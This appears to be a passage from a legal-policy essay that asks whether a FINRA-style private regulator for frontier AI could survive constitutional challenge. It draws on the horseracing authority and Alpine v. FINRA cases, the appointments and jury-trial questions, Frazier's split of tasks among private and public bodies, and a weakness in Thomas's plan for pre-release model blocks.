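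In June 2026, Judge Duncan (2026) held for the court in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority cannot investigate, search, issue subpoenas, impose fines or seek injunctions without the FTC's permission. The FTC could overturn a penalty afterwards, but the penalty took effect at once unless an official suspended it, and the accused might settle before the FTC looked at the case.

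The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in 2025. It relied on the fact that anyone the Authority punishes can seek review, and noted that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission first. The two courts partly disagreed about whether a power the FTC could take, but hadn't taken, counts as supervision. Parties from both cases and the federal government asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the petitions were still pending in early September 2026. Daily Racing Form reported that the Authority called the Fifth Circuit's ruling "expected" and said it would carry on while it waited for the Supreme Court.

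*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* raised a similar question about timing. FINRA sanctioned Alpine, a brokerage, in 2022, then concluded that Alpine was disobeying the order and began a fast-track process to expel it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case, because winning later would not help a firm that had already closed. FINRA could still hold its own hearing. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA's structure is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

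### Who appoints the board

Review before punishment would not resolve every constitutional objection. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA enforces federal law through people who were not appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. Morgan's organization, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about the racing authority, reasoning that the appointment requirement applies only to government bodies and the authority is private.

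In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government if Congress created it by statute to serve public purposes and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Having officials choose most of an AI body's board is therefore risky. A court might treat the directors as federal officers, and the president might then be able to dismiss them. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports that presidents can now dismiss members of independent agencies. Thomas's plan, in which the existing directors choose the independent ones, reduces that risk.

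Other challenges concern the right to a jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go to court, where the accused can have a jury, if it wants fines for securities fraud. Ryan (2026) raises the loss of jury trials as a concern about FINRA, the PCAOB and the racing authority. *Between Contract and Command* (2026) argues that FINRA's critics treat it too much like a public agency and overlook the contracts behind its authority. That is a good defence of an organisation that firms can leave, but a weaker one where the law requires firms to join before they can do business.

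### Frazier's division of labour

Frazier wrote the Cato Institute essay that proposes several specialized regulators, and much of the reasoning behind it is constitutional. In the abstract of a longer paper, reproduced by Legal Theory Blog, he calls the argument for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete. The essay, Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, sorts a regulator's tasks by how much they coerce:

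- Private bodies, which may compete with each other, do research, write standards, test models and audit companies.
- A hybrid body can issue provisional certificates and recommend repairs, using published criteria.
- An agency decides whether to compel disclosure, punish a developer, suspend a model or exclude a company from the market. A private body can make these decisions only if they wait for prompt and independent agency review.

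Frazier also wants Congress to set deadlines for the agency's review, name the court that hears appeals, and decide in advance whether a developer may deploy a disputed model with temporary safeguards. He argues that splitting the work among several bodies makes the constitutional questions more manageable. But the arrangement's legality depends mostly on the agency's review, which would protect a single body from constitutional challenges about as well as several.

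Based on these cases, an AI body is most likely to survive a court challenge if Congress grants its powers by statute, the overseeing agency can rewrite the body's rules as well as approve them, and no penalty takes effect until the agency has reviewed it. The statute can also settle how antitrust law applies to the body, which a voluntary body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI can't do for itself.

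The weakest legal point in Thomas's plan is that the body could block a model's release before the developer could appeal. A developer could compare this to Alpine's expulsion, although delaying a release does less permanent damage than closing a firm. The body could instead recommend a block, and the agency could order it within, say, 72 hours. That order would probably be lawful even if officials hardly read the evidence, but the agency's review would be a real check only if its staff could understand the evidence in that time.
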